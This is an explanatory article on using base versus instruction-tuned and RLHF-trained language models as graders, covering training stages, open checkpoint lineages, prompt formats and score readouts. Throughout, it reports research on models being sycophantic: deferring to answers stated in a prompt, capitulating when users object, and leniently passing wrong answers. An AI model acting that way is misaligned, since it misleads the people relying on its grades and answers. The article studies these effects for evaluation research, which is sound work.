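# Base models compared with instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained models as graders of the same outputs

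## What base and post-trained models are, and how a model grades

A large language model can grade text as well as write it. A developer gives the model a question and a response, asks how good the response is, and uses the reply in place of a human's grade. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Most people who want a judge pick a finished chat assistant, which is the last in a series of saved versions, or checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints can also grade to some extent. One of them is the base model, which has been trained only to predict text. All the training after that is called post-training. If the base model and the assistant grade the same outputs, the differences between their grades show which of the assistant's grading habits came from post-training.

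### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process doesn't require the model to answer anyone. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms,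 then stops.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is usually the first step in turning a base model into a post-trained one. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from example instructions, each followed by a good response, in a fixed template that marks who is speaking. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, a base model may continue with a list of questions about other capitals, while an instruction-tuned model answers "Paris."

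In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two whole responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give each response a score r, so that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the picks rank responses but don't establish how good a response must be to be acceptable. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training.

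In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces human preferences as the source of the reward. It checks the model's final answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward only if the answer is correct.

OLMo 2, a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through these stages in order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version had instruction tuning on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on about 367,000, then RLVR on mathematics problems and on prompts with checkable constraints. To make the preference pairs for DPO, the team collected responses from 20 models and had GPT-4o, itself a post-trained model, rate them instead of human raters. GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, so OLMo 2's training already relied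 on another language model's grades.

Not every model goes through these stages in this order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor family, which includes a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. A base model is one that has not yet had a separate stage of instruction or preference training, but it may well have seen many instructions. The Olmo 3 team, for example, deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of base training.

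### Three ways to ask for a grade

Suppose the question is how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. Response A gives the correct answer, 2 hours 35 minutes. Response B is friendly and well organized, but it subtracts 14 from 17 and 15 from 40 and gets the wrong answer, 3 hours 25 minutes.

One way to grade B is to show the judge only the question and B, and ask for a score on a fixed numerical scale. A sound judge of the train question would put B near the bottom. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 to 9 for translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words. Their translation prompt ends with "Score:", and they sampled ten scores for each item and averaged them.

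Another way is to show the judge A and B together and ask which is better, in which case a sound judge picks A. Lambert reprints the prompt that the chat benchmark MT-Bench made popular. It instructs the judge to give a short explanation followed by one of three symbols, for A, B or a tie, and not to let the order or length of the responses influence its decision.

In the last format, the judge gives a verdict. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave each judge a problem and a proposed answer, let it reason step by step, and had it end with the word "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. The right verdict for B is "incorrect".

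The grading format determines what an experimenter can see. A lenient judge will pass output B when asked for a verdict and give it a 7 when asked for a score, but it may still pick output A over B every time, because it can't favor both in a pairwise comparison unless it calls a tie. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses true-or-false verdicts because a ranking can hide whether any of the ranked outputs is right.

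### Why a judge might be too generous

In all three formats, the model grades by predicting tokens, using the same weights that preference training has shaped. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people tend to prefer agreeable responses. Preference training builds that preference into the weights, and the suspicion being tested is that this makes the model too generous when it grades.

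The last step is weak, because the argument works only if the habit of agreeing with the user extends to approving of text that somebody else wrote. A user who asks for a grade may well want to hear about the faults. The habit might extend that far, but the preference data alone don't show that it does.

Judges in actual use often err on the generous side. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that decide whether a computer-operating agent has finished its task, finds about three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, pooled over all judges. For the strongest judges, the ratio is closer to two to one. These judges include finished products such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, so the ratios can't show when in training the models became generous.

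Post-trained models also differ widely in how leniently they grade. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On the benchmark's "near-agreement items", the leniency rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the earlier Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. All these models are post-trained, so post-training as such can't be enough to make a judge lenient, though some kinds of it might be.

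### Four effects that look alike

"Too generous" runs together several things that a judge can have separately.

Leniency is a tendency to accept outputs more often, or score them higher, than their quality warrants. A judge can be lenient without giving numerical scores or deferring to anyone. For example, a judge that gives only pass/fail verdicts and passes half of all wrong answers is lenient, even if its verdicts don't change when somebody writes an answer into the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) measures leniency as the judge's acceptance rate minus the acceptance rate human graders agree on. When most of the worked examples in the prompt ended in acceptance, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one question-answering dataset, 29.5 points above the human rate. When the examples were skewed toward rejection, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate.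 A prompt can therefore make a judge lenient without any change to its weights, which is one more reason to hold the prompt fixed when comparing checkpoints.

Score inflation means that a judge's scores are higher on average than the reference scores, which usually come from people. A judge can inflate scores without any tendency to be lenient. For example, a judge that picks whole numbers from 0 to 9 at random, each equally often, averages 4.5 regardless of what it grades. Its scores are inflated by 2.5 points on a weak set of outputs that human graders gave an average of 2, and are 2.5 points too low on a strong set with a human average of 7.

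Score concentration is heavy use of one or a few scores regardless of the input. If a judge gives every output a 5 and the human average is also 5, its scores are as concentrated as possible but not inflated. They are too low for the good outputs and too high for the bad ones, and these errors cancel out on average. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model, gave a 5 to more than half of the responses it graded. Whether those scores were also inflated depends on how many of the responses deserved a 5.

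Deference is movement toward an answer that someone states in the prompt. For example, a judge might grade both train responses correctly until the prompt adds that a colleague got 3 hours 25 minutes, and then pass B and fail A. It has made one wrong acceptance and one wrong rejection, with no overall lean toward passing. A deferential judge can even look harsh if the answers stated in its prompts tend to contradict the ones it is grading. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a closely related effect, in which the prompt includes a score from an earlier attempt. The experiment uses eight models and 20 tasks to test whether the new score is independent of the earlier one.

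### Three rival accounts

One account is that post-training makes models more lenient graders. It predicts that within a lineage (a base model and the checkpoints trained from its weights), the base model grades with no particular bias toward leniency or strictness, and later checkpoints accept wrong answers more often. Most of the increase should come during preference training. RLVR should add little, because it rewards correct answers regardless of how appealing they are.

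A second account holds that the tendency to agree with a stated answer comes from pretraining. One possible but unproven reason is that stated answers in ordinary writing are more often right than wrong, and the text that follows tends to agree with them. The best support comes from Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, who tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages and found deference to a stated answer in every base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that dates the effect of a suggested answer to the first few billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining, out of roughly four trillion for the 7-billion-parameter model. If leniency has the same origin, the base judge should already be lenient, and post-training should only strengthen or weaken that leniency. This inference is uncertain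 because Yao and colleagues measured deference in answering questions, not leniency in grading.

The third account is that post-training mainly improves the ability to grade, and it may explain more than the other two. Lambert describes the view that post-training elicits a great deal of ability that a base model already has but can't yet express as answers to questions. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor problem-solving of Llama 3 base models to unfamiliarity with the question-and-answer format, and Sato and colleagues suspect that the varied scores of their base models partly reflect weak instruction-following.

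A post-trained judge that is more accurate than its base model can look more lenient or stricter, depending on how many of the answers are right. Suppose the base model decides by coin toss, while the post-trained model accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, the base model accepts about 50 and the post-trained model accepts 74 (72 right, 2 wrong), so post-training seems to have made the judge more lenient. If only 20 are right, the base model still accepts about 50 but the post-trained model accepts 26 (18 right, 8 wrong), so post-training seems to have made the judge stricter, even though the post-trained model applied the same standards in both cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the general rule that the raw acceptance rate of an error-prone judge overstates accuracy when few answers are right and understates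 it when many are.

So the overall acceptance rate can't distinguish the first account from the third. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is a better guide. If post-training creates leniency, a judge should accept more wrong answers afterwards. If it mainly teaches grading, the judge should accept fewer, unless the base judge was already rejecting nearly everything. Both may happen at once, and separating them requires measuring discrimination (how well the grades distinguish good outputs from bad ones) as well as leniency.

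Different effects may also have different explanations. Yao and colleagues found that both base and post-trained models deferred to an answer in the prompt. Capitulation, in which a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint they tested.

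## Choosing checkpoints that differ only in post-training

To find the training stage at which a grading habit appears, an experimenter needs two checkpoints that differ only in that stage. Within a lineage, the later checkpoint starts from the earlier one's weights, so any difference between them comes from the training in between. A base model from one family and an assistant from another also differ in pretraining data and competence, and the gap in competence can be large. When Ettinger and colleagues ran assistants of similar size on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.0 and OLMo 2 7B Instruct scored 30.1. If Qwen2.5 Instruct caught more mistakes than the OLMo 2 base model when grading the same solutions, the reason might be post-training, or Qwen might simply be better at mathematics.

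### What each contrast identifies

The widest contrast is between the base model and the final release. It answers the practical question of whether the finished assistant grades differently from its base, but it combines the effects of every post-training stage, and those effects can cancel out. Suppose a base model accepts 30% of wrong answers, SFT teaches it to grade and cuts that to 15%, and DPO then makes it more lenient and raises the rate back to 30%. The base and the final release would look equally lenient, even though both stages had large effects.

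Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint isolates the effect of preference training, but only for that SFT checkpoint. The effect of a training stage can depend a good deal on the starting checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the SFT checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and, separately, on its DPO checkpoint. The score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 45.8 to 42.7 for the SFT checkpoint and rose from 48.6 to 50.2 for the DPO checkpoint. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, they don't give a single effect of RLVR that an experimenter could apply to another model.

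The preference data matter at least as much. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model capitulates on factual questions that it first answers correctly. In Olmo 3 7B, the capitulation rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, but in Tülu 3 8B, which went through the same kinds of stages, it fell slightly at DPO.

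Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise to one half of Olmo 3's preference data, where a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every preferred response and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected response. Training on such pairs gave a capitulation rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Both runs used the same method, SFT checkpoint and teacher models. If DPO turned out to make Olmo 3 a more lenient judge, the finding would therefore apply only to Olmo 3's preference pairs until someone repeated it in a lineage with different pairs.

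Checkpoints from different post-training stages also differ in both data and training method. To separate these effects, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint further on the preferred responses alone, as examples to imitate. Capitulation rose by less than half as much as under DPO, so most of the effect depended on contrasting preferred responses with rejected ones. The same control would work for leniency, though it requires training a checkpoint as well as downloading one.

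The last stage needs care too, because in Olmo 3 it combines RLVR with training on general chat, where no program can check the answer and a language model judge supplies the reward. For the Instruct version, Ettinger and colleagues also ran this stage from two DPO candidates and chose among the results partly by what they call a "vibe test". A rise in leniency after this stage could therefore come from how the judge scored chat answers or how the team chose the final model, rather than from rewards for correct answers.

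### The open lineages

The table lists lineages open enough for these comparisons. The last four rows give the sizes that Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*; some of the developers also offer other sizes.

| Lineage | Parameters | Checkpoints | Instruction data or model involvement before post-training |
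|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, with many intermediate checkpoints; SFT; DPO; final Instruct (RLVR) | Instruction data make up 11–17% of the last part of base training |
| Tülu 3 | 8B and larger | Llama 3.1 base; SFT; DPO; final (RLVR) | Llama's pretraining data not public |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | Base; Think-SFT; Think-DPO; Think (RL) | 6% instruction data and 8% worked reasoning in midtraining |
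| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | Think-SFT; Instruct-SFT; Instruct-DPO; Instruct (RL) | Same base as Think |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | Base; separate RL branches for mathematics, code, instruction-following, general chat and a mix | Same base as Think |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | Base; Instruct | Pretraining data not public |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | Base; Instruct | Earlier instruct models filtered the data and wrote some of it |
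| Gemma 2 | 9B | Base; Instruct | Pretraining data not public |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | Base; Instruct | Pretraining data not public |

The base-and-instruct pairs only allow a comparison of a model before and after all of its post-training. They are useful for checking whether a result from OLMo or Tülu holds in other model families, but if it doesn't, they can't show which post-training stage caused the difference.

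### Three paths through Olmo 3

Olmo 3 offers the most comparisons, but its checkpoint names can be misleading. The team trained Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT, not directly from the base model, because this raised the average benchmark score by 3.3 points in a 7B trial. Instruct-SFT has therefore had two rounds of supervised training, the first on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models and the second on about 2.2 million examples with such traces removed. OLMo 2 is the better choice for studying what ordinary instruction tuning does to a base model.

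Comparing Think-SFT with Instruct-SFT isolates the second round of fine-tuning, but that round starts from a model the first round already changed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the same caution about their finding that Instruct-SFT recovers some of the output variety that Think-SFT had lost.

The Think and Instruct paths apply the same methods in the same order to different data. If leniency rises at DPO in one path but not the other, DPO alone can't explain the rise. However, Think models write out their reasoning before they answer and Instruct models don't, so a difference in grades could come from the written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues dealt with this by inserting an empty reasoning block, which makes a Think model answer at once. Accuracy then dropped by 18% on grade-school mathematics and by 32% on geometry.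 A Think judge run this way might therefore pass more wrong answers only because it has become worse at spotting them.

The RL-Zero branches use no supervised examples or preference pairs. The mathematics branch is trained on about 13,300 problems with checkable answers, which makes it the best available test of whether rewards for correctness alone change how a model grades. If it accepts more wrong answers than the base model does, preference training isn't necessary for leniency. If it accepts fewer, that supports the view that post-training mainly improves the ability to grade.

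As a control, Ettinger and colleagues also trained the base model with randomly assigned rewards, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. A grading study could do the same. Having this model grade the same outputs would show how much of any change comes from reinforcement learning, whatever it rewards.

### Why "base" is not a clean category

A base model's training text may contain instructions, and post-trained models may have helped select or write that text. The assumption behind all these contrasts, that the base model is untouched by post-training, may therefore be wrong.

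Gupta and colleagues, citing the Qwen2.5 developers' report, say the developers used Qwen2-Instruct models to filter and balance the pretraining data, and two larger instruct models to write some of it. They suggest this may be why the Qwen2.5 base model, unlike the other four base models they tested, is swayed by misleading cues about as easily as an instruct model. They add that comparing checkpoints can't test this explanation.

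The OLMo reports are more detailed. Walsh and colleagues split the base training of OLMo 2 into a long pretraining stage, mostly on web pages, and a short midtraining stage on selected data. For the 7B model, they did three midtraining runs of 50 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting weights. About 17% of each run came from FLAN, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. Other models wrote some of the mathematics text. GPT-4o wrote about 230 million tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote most of a 6.5-billion-token set that the runs drew from.

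The OLMo 2 team used two classifiers to select web pages for midtraining. One scores pages from 0 to 5 for academic content and polish, and its developers had trained it on more than 400,000 pages labelled by Llama 3 70B Instruct. The OLMo 2 base model therefore learned partly from text that a post-trained model's labels had helped to select, before any post-training of its own.

The reasoning data in Olmo 3's midtraining come close to grading practice. Some traces target a skill the team calls "evaluation", and the tasks include debugging a program. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including this data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The team didn't measure grading, but a model that gets better at mathematics will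 probably also get better at noticing a wrong sum.

Instruction data in a base model's midtraining can hide a real effect. Suppose instruction training makes judges more lenient, so that a base model with no instruction data would accept 20% of wrong answers and the finished assistant accepts 40%. If midtraining has already raised the base model's rate to 35%, the comparison shows a rise of 5 percentage points instead of 20.

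Midtraining can make post-training seem to have different effects in different model families. Suppose family A's midtraining includes many true-or-false exercises, family B's includes none, and both families then go through identical post-training. A's base model already gives sensible verdicts, while B's base model guesses, so post-training seems to improve B far more. The finished judges may be equally good, and the apparent difference in post-training comes from when each family was trained on this kind of task.

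The OLMo models offer a partial remedy because the team releases checkpoints from before midtraining. An experimenter can have the end-of-pretraining checkpoint, the finished base and the post-trained models all grade the same outputs, and see whether a habit appears before post-training begins. But the end-of-pretraining checkpoint shouldn't just replace the finished base. Midtraining raised OLMo 2 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 24.1 to 67.5, so a judge from before that stage will miss many errors because it is weak at arithmetic.

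### Size, tokenizer and template

Model size is the easiest variable to hold fixed, and it should be held fixed because larger models often capitulate more, as Blank and colleagues found. Qwen3-32B capitulated 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, though both are post-trained. A comparison between a small base model and a large assistant could therefore show this kind of difference even if post-training had no effect. Models of different sizes in the same family may also differ in other ways. For example, OLMo 2 7B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the 13B version on 5.6 trillion.

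Both checkpoints should use the same tokenizer and the same chat template, which instruction tuning introduces. Gupta and colleagues used each instruct model's tokenizer for its base model too, so that the two received byte-identical prompts and differed only in their weights. However, a base model may have had no training on the special tokens that open and close a turn.

When Ettinger and colleagues included these tokens in the instruction data during midtraining, the model began to produce them in its answers. The scoring program could no longer parse those answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team removed both the tokens and the template from the instruction data, so the finished Olmo 3 base model did not learn the chat format from that data.

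It is safer to run both checkpoints in both the chat template and plain text. Using only the chat template puts the base model in an unfamiliar format, and giving each checkpoint the format that suits it changes the prompt along with the weights. If the checkpoints' grades differ only with the chat template, the difference probably reflects the base model's trouble with that format. A difference that persists in plain text is better evidence of a change in grading.

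Sampling settings also belong on the list. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to appear, so a base judge at 1.0 would give more scattered scores than an assistant at 0.6, even if both assigned the same probabilities.

### What the open checkpoints leave out

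Most of the evidence from these comparisons comes from small models. Gupta and colleagues compared pairs with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Karouzos and colleagues used models with 7 billion, and Blank and colleagues followed the post-training stages of models with 7 and 8 billion. Larger checkpoints are available, including 32-billion-parameter models in both OLMo families, so the focus on small models is partly due to the computing power that larger ones require.

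Outside researchers can measure how lenient a frontier judge is but can't compare it with its own base model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, and no public base checkpoint of any of them is known. To attribute that leniency to post-training, researchers have to extrapolate from much smaller models, and Blank and colleagues' results on capitulation suggest that such behavior can change a great deal with model size. Open-weight models don't always come with a base model either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no released base, although they were able to test the base version of Qwen3 8B.

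## Getting a usable grade from a base model

An assistant model will usually give a grade when asked for one. A base model from the same lineage will continue the text, and the continuation may be a grade, a second copy of the instructions or another student's answer. The experimenter can make a grade more likely through the prompt and through the readout, the rule that turns the model's output into a grade. Most choices of prompt and readout suit one model better than the other, so they can create a difference in leniency or hide one.

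### Instructions or worked examples

A zero-shot prompt describes the task without showing a finished example. For the train question, it would contain a request for a score from 1 to 5, followed by the question and the response, and end with "Score:". This favours the post-trained model, which was trained on many such requests. Sato and colleagues gave base and post-trained judges the same zero-shot prompt, which keeps the comparison simple but uses the format that suits the base model least.

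A few-shot prompt shows several graded examples in one fixed layout, then the new item in the same layout with the grade missing. A base model can supply the grade by continuing the pattern, even if it doesn't treat any of the text as an instruction. A post-trained model can use the examples too, but they help the base model more, so few-shot prompts are usually the fairer format for comparing the two.

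*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that the judge also picks up how strict to be from the examples. A base model may depend on them even more, because it gets less from the instructions. A sensible precaution is to use as many wrong answers as right ones, shuffle their order, and repeat the comparison with several sets of examples. If the base model is more lenient than the tuned model with one set and stricter with another, the result reflects the choice of examples rather than a difference between the checkpoints.

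### Plain text or the chat template

The chat template favours the post-trained model, which has learned to answer after the template's markers. The base model has the advantage with a plain-text prompt, especially one that looks like a document in which a grade would naturally come next, such as a teacher's marking sheet.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses, so they had a pretrained model compare pairs of responses. The prompt began with a few examples in the same format as the question. It then gave a conversation, a principle such as preferring the less harmful response, and the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and ended with "The answer is:".

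Instead of having the model write an answer, the team read its probabilities for (A) and (B), rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the result as a training label, so a label could be 70% for A and 30% for B. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. The team drew one of 16 principles at random for each of the 182,831 comparisons. The procedure suits a base model because it includes worked examples, uses no chat markers, and requires the model to predict only one short answer.

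### Reading a score from the text or the probabilities

The experimenter can let the model write freely and look for a score in the text, or read the probability the model gives each possible score at the point where the score should appear. Free generation favours the post-trained model, which has learned to answer and stop. Reading the probabilities is the better option for a base model, because it yields a grade even when the model would most likely have written something else.

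Suppose the prompt ends with "Score:" and a base model gives scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 0.30, and the other 0.70 is on tokens that aren't scores, such as line breaks. Dividing each probability by 0.30 renormalises them, meaning that they now add up to 1. The most likely score is 4. The expected score, which is the average weighted by probability, is

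(1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.05) / 0.30 = 1.02 / 0.30 = 3.4.

Suppose the post-trained model assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02 to scores 3, 4 and 5. Its most likely score and its expected score are both 4.

| Readout | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 |
| Expected score | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Sampled outputs with no score | 70% | 0% |

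The models look equally generous by their most likely scores, but the post-trained model looks 0.6 points more generous by expected scores, so whether it looks more generous depends only on the readout.

The 0.6-point gap comes from the base model's uncertainty. Uncertainty pulls the expected score toward the middle of the scale whether the output is good or bad, as it does for a judge that picks scores at random. If the post-trained model had instead put 0.96 probability on a score of 2, and the base model had leaned toward 2 with the same uncertainty, the post-trained model would have looked stricter by expected score.

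For post-trained judges, the expected score is usually more accurate than the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judges on pairs of responses for which people had marked the better one. The expected judgement was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, its accuracy on one benchmark was 72.2% with the most likely score and 79.3% with the expected score. Much of the difference came from the 35% of pairs in which the most likely scores were tied, where the expected scores were still 69% accurate.

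Averaging several sampled scores approximates the expected score. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that these averages agreed better with human graders than scores from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.635 to 0.666 in one setting and from 0.273 to 0.346 in another. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scoring from probabilities usually beats taking a single decoded score.

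Wang and colleagues tested only post-trained judges, so the expected score may not have the same advantage in a base model. The expected score also isn't neutral between the checkpoints, as the example above shows. It is safest to report both readouts and to claim a difference in leniency only if it appears in both.

Sampling would also make the grades from the base model in the example noisy. Ten samples would give about three usable scores, with a 3% chance of none. An average of three scores would typically miss the true expected score by about 0.6 points, whereas an average of ten from the post-trained model would miss by about 0.06. The extra noise would make the base model look worse at telling good outputs from bad ones than it is.

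Renormalising avoids that noise, but it assumes that the discarded 0.70 of probability has nothing to do with the grade. If much of it is on the word "Excellent", the digit probabilities leave out evidence of a high grade. The experimenter should look at the most likely tokens that aren't scores, and add together the probabilities of different ways of writing the same score, such as "4" and "four".

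The same method works for verdicts and pairwise choices, using the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", or of A and B, instead of those of the scores. Yao and colleagues read answer letters this way in base and post-trained checkpoints. Anyone using this method needs to check that the most likely letter matches the answer the model writes out.

In pairwise grading, many judges favour the response in one position, first or second, so the usual practice is to grade each pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how the two results are combined. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge and ties allowed, picking a winner in each order and then combining the picks gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while averaging the probabilities over both orders before picking a winner gave 73.1%.

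Models can be biased toward a particular answer word. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) ranked eleven frontier models by how they responded to two forms of pushback: a claim that the opposite verdict is right, and a challenge that makes no claim. The two rankings were almost unrelated, though they were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no. But in the yes/no format, the models also shifted toward "no" under pressure, which is hard to distinguish from a change of mind. A grading experiment can guard against this by asking whether a response is correct in half the prompts and whether it contains a mistake in the other half. A judge that favours "yes" would then look lenient in the first half and strict in the second.

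### Letting the judge reason first

Written reasoning lets a judge redo the subtraction in the train question before grading the answer. This mainly helps the post-trained model, because a base model may reason well for a few lines and then start on another problem without reaching a verdict.

When Bai and colleagues wanted the judge to reason before choosing between (A) and (B), they replaced the pretrained model with one that RLHF had already trained to be helpful, because it typically wrote better reasoning. They also rewrote the prompt as a conversation. The two judges therefore differed in training, prompt format and whether they reasoned first, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF on grading.

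The reasoning also made the probabilities much less informative. It usually included an explicit choice of the better response, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. An assistant trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. The team fixed this by clamping the probabilities, which moves any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. With the narrower range, a 99% probability for (A) became a label of 60%. Clamping made the labels better for training, but it would be a poor way to measure grading because it turns nearly every confident judgement into one of two numbers.

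Wang and colleagues found the same narrowing in newer judges. On one benchmark, written reasoning cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the expected score was used as the grade, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But reasoning often helped smaller judges choose between two responses. On one benchmark, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 68.6% to 74.2%. Reasoning can therefore help or hurt depending on the grading format, and these results don't show which it would do with a base model.

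If an experiment uses reasoning, both checkpoints should reason, and the experimenter should sample several chains of reasoning for each item and average the results. Bai and colleagues got a small further gain from averaging over five chains.

Sato and colleagues note that judges today are mainly post-trained models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) used ten judges, all post-trained reasoning models that returned their grades as JSON. Giving a base model a prompt that asks for JSON but includes no examples partly tests whether the model can produce that format.

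### Counting the outputs that contain no grade

Some of a grader's outputs won't contain a usable grade, whatever the prompt. A base model may write no score, or invent several responses and score each one. A post-trained model may refuse, or discuss the response without giving a score. Either may give a score outside the scale.

The simplest solution is to drop these outputs, but this biases the comparison if the model fails more often on some items than on others. Suppose both checkpoints grade 100 wrong answers. The post-trained model gives a verdict on all of them and accepts 30. The base model gives a verdict on only 40 and accepts 12, which is also 30%, so the two look equally lenient.

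But suppose the 40 are short answers with obvious mistakes, and the base model failed to give usable grades for the long ones. The post-trained model might have accepted only 4 of those 40, and 26 of the other 60. The base model would then have accepted three times as many of the answers that both models graded. Dropping its failures hides this difference, because its grades on easy items are compared with the post-trained model's grades on easy and hard items together.

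The experimenter can compare the models on the items that both graded, as long as the report makes clear that the result covers only those items. The experimenter can also calculate how much the missing verdicts could matter. If the base model had rejected all 60 answers it left ungraded, its acceptance rate would be 12%. If it had accepted them all, the rate would be 72%. The post-trained model's 30% lies between the two, so the experimenter can't tell from these data which model is more lenient over all 100 answers.

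Replacing an out-of-range score with the nearest allowed value causes a different error. If the scale is 0 to 9 and a base model gives a mediocre translation 60, as if marking out of 100, the program records a 9. The model then looks very generous because it used the wrong scale. It is better to count such scores as unusable and report how many there were.

Token probabilities always yield a grade, but they replace missing outputs with grades based on very little probability. If a model puts a total probability of 0.001 on the five scores, renormalising still gives an expected score, but that score is weak evidence of what the model would do. The experimenter should report the total probability on valid grades for each checkpoint, separately for right and wrong outputs, and choose the minimum acceptable total before looking at the grades.

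A second model can also extract the grade from whatever the judge wrote. This can recover grades from many base-model outputs, but the second model may make its own mistakes, so it should process both checkpoints' outputs in the same way.

### How the setting can reverse the ranking

These choices can reverse which checkpoint looks better. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and instruct models on mathematics problems. They gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

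With no examples in the prompt, the Qwen3-8B base model solved 97.65% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, while the instruct version solved 67.93%. With eight examples, the instruct version did better, solving 96.06% compared with the base model's 92.95%. The ranking of the two Qwen3-14B models reversed in the same way.

The result also depended on which program checked the answers. On Math-500, a harder set, the Qwen3-8B base model led by 12.4 points with one program and was level with the other model with another.

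The 30-point gap without examples probably has a lot to do with how the team ran the models. They started each base-model attempt with a different first token, which produced 20 varied solutions. They sampled the instruct models at a temperature of 0.05, so the 20 attempts would usually be almost the same. The instruct models also had to answer in JSON, while the base models could write freely and a small extra model picked out their answers. Four instruct models of very different sizes, from Qwen3-8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, all scored between 67% and 70%, which suggests a shared problem with the set-up more than a shared weakness in arithmetic.

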